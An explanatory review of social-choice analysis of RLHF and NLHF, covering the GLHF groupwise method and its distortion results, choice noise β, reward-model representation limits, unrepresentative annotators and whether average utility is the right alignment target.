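Brodkey and colleagues ran the study to test their own method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF). The developer names groups in advance, such as people aged 45 and over or people who work from home, and a person may belong to several. GLHF keeps a policy for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policy for each of those groups.

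With enough data, no single permitted policy beats GLHF by more than a negligible margin in any group's comparisons. The argument behind NLHF's guarantee then applies to each group separately, so every group gets at least ℓ/L of the average utility that its own best permitted policy would give it. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

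In a second study, Brodkey and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, score six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, two of which were wrong. The model scored them while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The researchers combined separate ratings from the same persona to create 1,664 artificial respondents, so the study measures disagreement simulated by a language model.

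The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over runs. "GLHF, one group" is the same method with everyone in a single group.

| Method | Coffee, β infinite | Coffee, β = 4 | Sky answers, β infinite | Sky answers, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GLHF, one group | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Reference policy, untrained | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

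Most of the gap between 1.28 and 1.08 comes from giving every group the same policy, rather than from using comparisons instead of ratings. Each group's benchmark is the best policy for that group alone, and one policy cannot match several such benchmarks when the groups want different coffees. Even if every rating were known, a single policy would leave some group with a distortion above 1. GLHF does not have to give everyone the same policy, and its distortion for the whole coffee population was 0.992, slightly better than the best single policy.

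When groups of users overlap, a policy's distortion can be higher for the whole population than for any one group. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who all want the same response. One group contains the first and second types, and another contains the second and third. A policy that satisfies only the second type has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 overall, because the same satisfied users are counted in both groups.

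The worst-group figures probably overstate the loss for a typical group. Brodkey and colleagues chose several groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they explored the coffee data before choosing them.

The results also hint at how β affects distortion. NLHF's worst-group distortion was slightly higher with perfectly reliable choices (an infinite β) than at a β of 4, as expected if reliable choices hide how much people care. But the differences are small, and noise can matter more when data are scarce. When GLHF learned from random pairs of sky answers, its distortion fell from 1.53 at a β of 0.5 to 1.10 at an infinite β.

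### Measuring disagreement and β

Ratings can also give a tighter bound for a particular population than the worst case does. Let G be the average utility users would have if each got their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best permitted policy. Brodkey and colleagues prove a result that, for NLHF with known win rates, becomes

AvgUtil(π_NLHF) ≥ AvgUtil(π*) − (L/ℓ − 1)·G.

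Suppose β is 5, users would average 0.80 if each got their own favourite response, and the best single policy gives them an average of 0.75. NLHF then gives them at least 0.67, a distortion of at most 1.11, whereas the worst-case guarantee alone would allow a distortion of up to 2.53. The bound is much less useful when the KL limit rules out the response most people want, because that makes G large. It also doesn't cover RLHF, which may choose a policy that loses to another policy in the KL ball.

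PRISM is an obvious place to look for estimates of G. It collects individual people's feedback on language models, and Brodkey and colleagues cite it as evidence that preferences vary. Estimating G requires many people to rate the same responses, because ratings of different responses don't show how much people disagree about any one of them.

Researchers cannot estimate β from agreement between annotators. Suppose two randomly chosen annotators agree about a pair 60% of the time. All annotators may prefer the same response and pick it 72% of the time. Or each may always pick the response they prefer, with 72% preferring one and 28% the other. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask the same person the same question twice, far enough apart that the person doesn't just repeat a remembered answer.

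If a person values two responses 0.3 apart and is asked twice which is better, the two answers should match 55% of the time if β is 2.2, 68% if it is 4.6, and 91% if it is 10. Repeating a modest number of questions could therefore show whether β for human judges is in the range where the exponential loss matters.

### When one score cannot fit everyone

RLHF violates most of voting theorists' standard requirements for a good rule, yet it performs well in practice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, try to explain this by finding mild conditions under which RLHF behaves better. According to the summary of their result by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, RLHF follows the majority on every pair if a single person labels each comparison, and it also picks any response that beats all the others.

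RLHF's worst-case loss would be much smaller if it followed the majority's preferences. Without a KL limit, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative has a distortion of at most L/ℓ, half of Alipour and Goyal's general upper bound for RLHF. In the joke example, a reward model that matched the majority's preferences would rank the pun above the Latin joke and avoid the exponential loss.

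The condition is realistic for long texts, because the same two texts are rarely compared twice. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's answer. If the only person who compares the pun with the Latin joke loves Latin, following the majority means ranking the Latin joke above the pun. So the result is less reassuring about users who disagree than it first seems.

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes a score from it, so responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One comes from giving the same embedding to responses that people distinguish, and the other comes from win rates that no single set of scores can reproduce.

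A more detailed embedding reduces the error from merging, but it can increase the other part of the error by revealing more conflicts between win rates. In experiments on three real datasets, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A larger or more expressive reward model therefore does not reliably solve the problem of disagreement. The theory extends to DPO.

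Their test for a conflict among three responses is to add up the log-odds of the win rates around the loop:

log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c) + log-odds(c over a).

If one set of scores can fit all three win rates, the sum is zero. In the joke example with β at 5, the sum is 0.89 − 3.28 + 3.40, or about 1.0, so no single set of scores fits. But the majorities form no cycle, since c beats both other jokes and a beats b. Counting majority cycles in real data would miss this kind of conflict.

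Prediction error is also a poor warning sign. In the joke example, when c dominates the data, the reward model's avoidable error is only about 0.2% of its total error. Yet RLHF loses 85% of the achievable utility if the model cannot produce c. Conversely, a preference cycle among three equally useful responses causes no loss of average utility, however badly the reward scores fit.

### Assumptions that both papers share

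Gölz et al. and Oko et al. give every user the same β. If some users choose more carefully than others, the careful ones gain more influence than the strength of their preferences justifies. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from x and 0 from y but choose carelessly, with a β of 1. The other half get 0.2 from y and 0 from x but choose very carefully, with a β of 20. Then y wins 63% of comparisons, although x's average utility is five times y's. If everyone had a β of 4.6, x would win 64%.

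Gölz and colleagues point out that requiring utilities to lie between 0 and 1 is a weaker assumption than is usual in work on distortion, since it doesn't require each person's utilities to add up to 1 or each person's favourite to be worth 1. It is harder to decide where to put zero, and the choice affects the measured loss. If the lowest rating is worth 0, and the best policy averages 0.6 and the actual one 0.5, the ratio is 1.2. If the lowest rating is really worth half as much as the highest, the averages become 0.8 and 0.75, and the ratio falls to 1.07. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on this choice, and on treating a rating of 4 as worth the same to everyone who gives it.

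More seriously, the judges may not resemble the users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not represent society's preferences. None of the methods in the dispute, including NLHF, protects against this problem.

In the recipe example, suppose the short recipe is worth only 0.05 to the 70% of users without a nut allergy. With β at 4.6 and representative judges, the long recipe wins 61% of comparisons. If only 10% of the judges are allergic, it wins 49.7%, and both RLHF and NLHF favour the short recipe. With no binding KL limit, users then get less than an eighth of the utility they could have had. With representative judges, the best achievable utility is at most 2.34 times what users get under NLHF.

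The theorems also treat each prompt separately, whereas a user asks about many things. Suppose one prompt in ten is as bad as the joke example, with an average utility of 0.030 where 0.194 was possible. On the other nine, RLHF achieves the best possible average of 0.8. Over all ten prompts, the average utility is 0.723 instead of 0.739, a ratio of only 1.02. The overall loss can therefore be small even when RLHF does very badly on some prompts.

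Real reward models also have to generalise, which Halpern and colleagues divide into generalising to new responses, to new prompts, and from the annotators to a wider population. Generalisation could reduce the loss or increase it. A reward model trained on other prompts where puns often beat Latin jokes might rank them correctly here, but it might also carry an error from one prompt to many others.

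### Is average utility the right target?

Average utility can rise while a minority becomes worse off. When Brodkey and colleagues relaxed NLHF's KL limit in the coffee study, overall distortion fell, but distortion rose for women, people aged 45 and over, and people who rated their coffee expertise between 1 and 4.

Gölz and colleagues reply that high average utility is only a minimum requirement. Someone who cares only about the worst-off user could reject even that requirement. They would prefer a policy that gives every user a utility of 0.5 to one that gives 90% of users 1 and the rest 0, even though the second has a higher average.

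In the joke example, RLHF does badly whether it is judged by the average user or the worst-off user. It always tells the Latin joke, which leaves 97% of users with nothing, while the reference policy gave the majority 0.1 and the minority 0.5. But the policy with the best average always tells the pun, which leaves the minority with nothing.

Developers can also seek a high average utility while limiting how much anyone is harmed. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to do this when each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. They measure each person's gain or loss relative to a model that chooses between two options at random. They summarise a model by its impact, a list of numbers showing how far its choices favour each feature. Each person's gain is a weighted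 sum of these numbers, so the average gain and any limits on harm are linear in them. Standard optimisation methods can therefore find the impact with the highest average gain within those limits.

Suppose 70% of users prefer x to y by 0.4 and 30% prefer y to x by 0.6. Compared with choosing at random, always choosing x gives the majority a gain of 0.2 and the minority a loss of 0.3, for an average gain of 0.05. If nobody may lose more than 0.1, the model can choose x only two thirds of the time, and the average gain falls by two thirds, to about 0.017.

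Wojtowicz and colleagues apply such rules to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Developers can use these rules only if they know the preferences of individuals or groups, not just the pooled comparisons.
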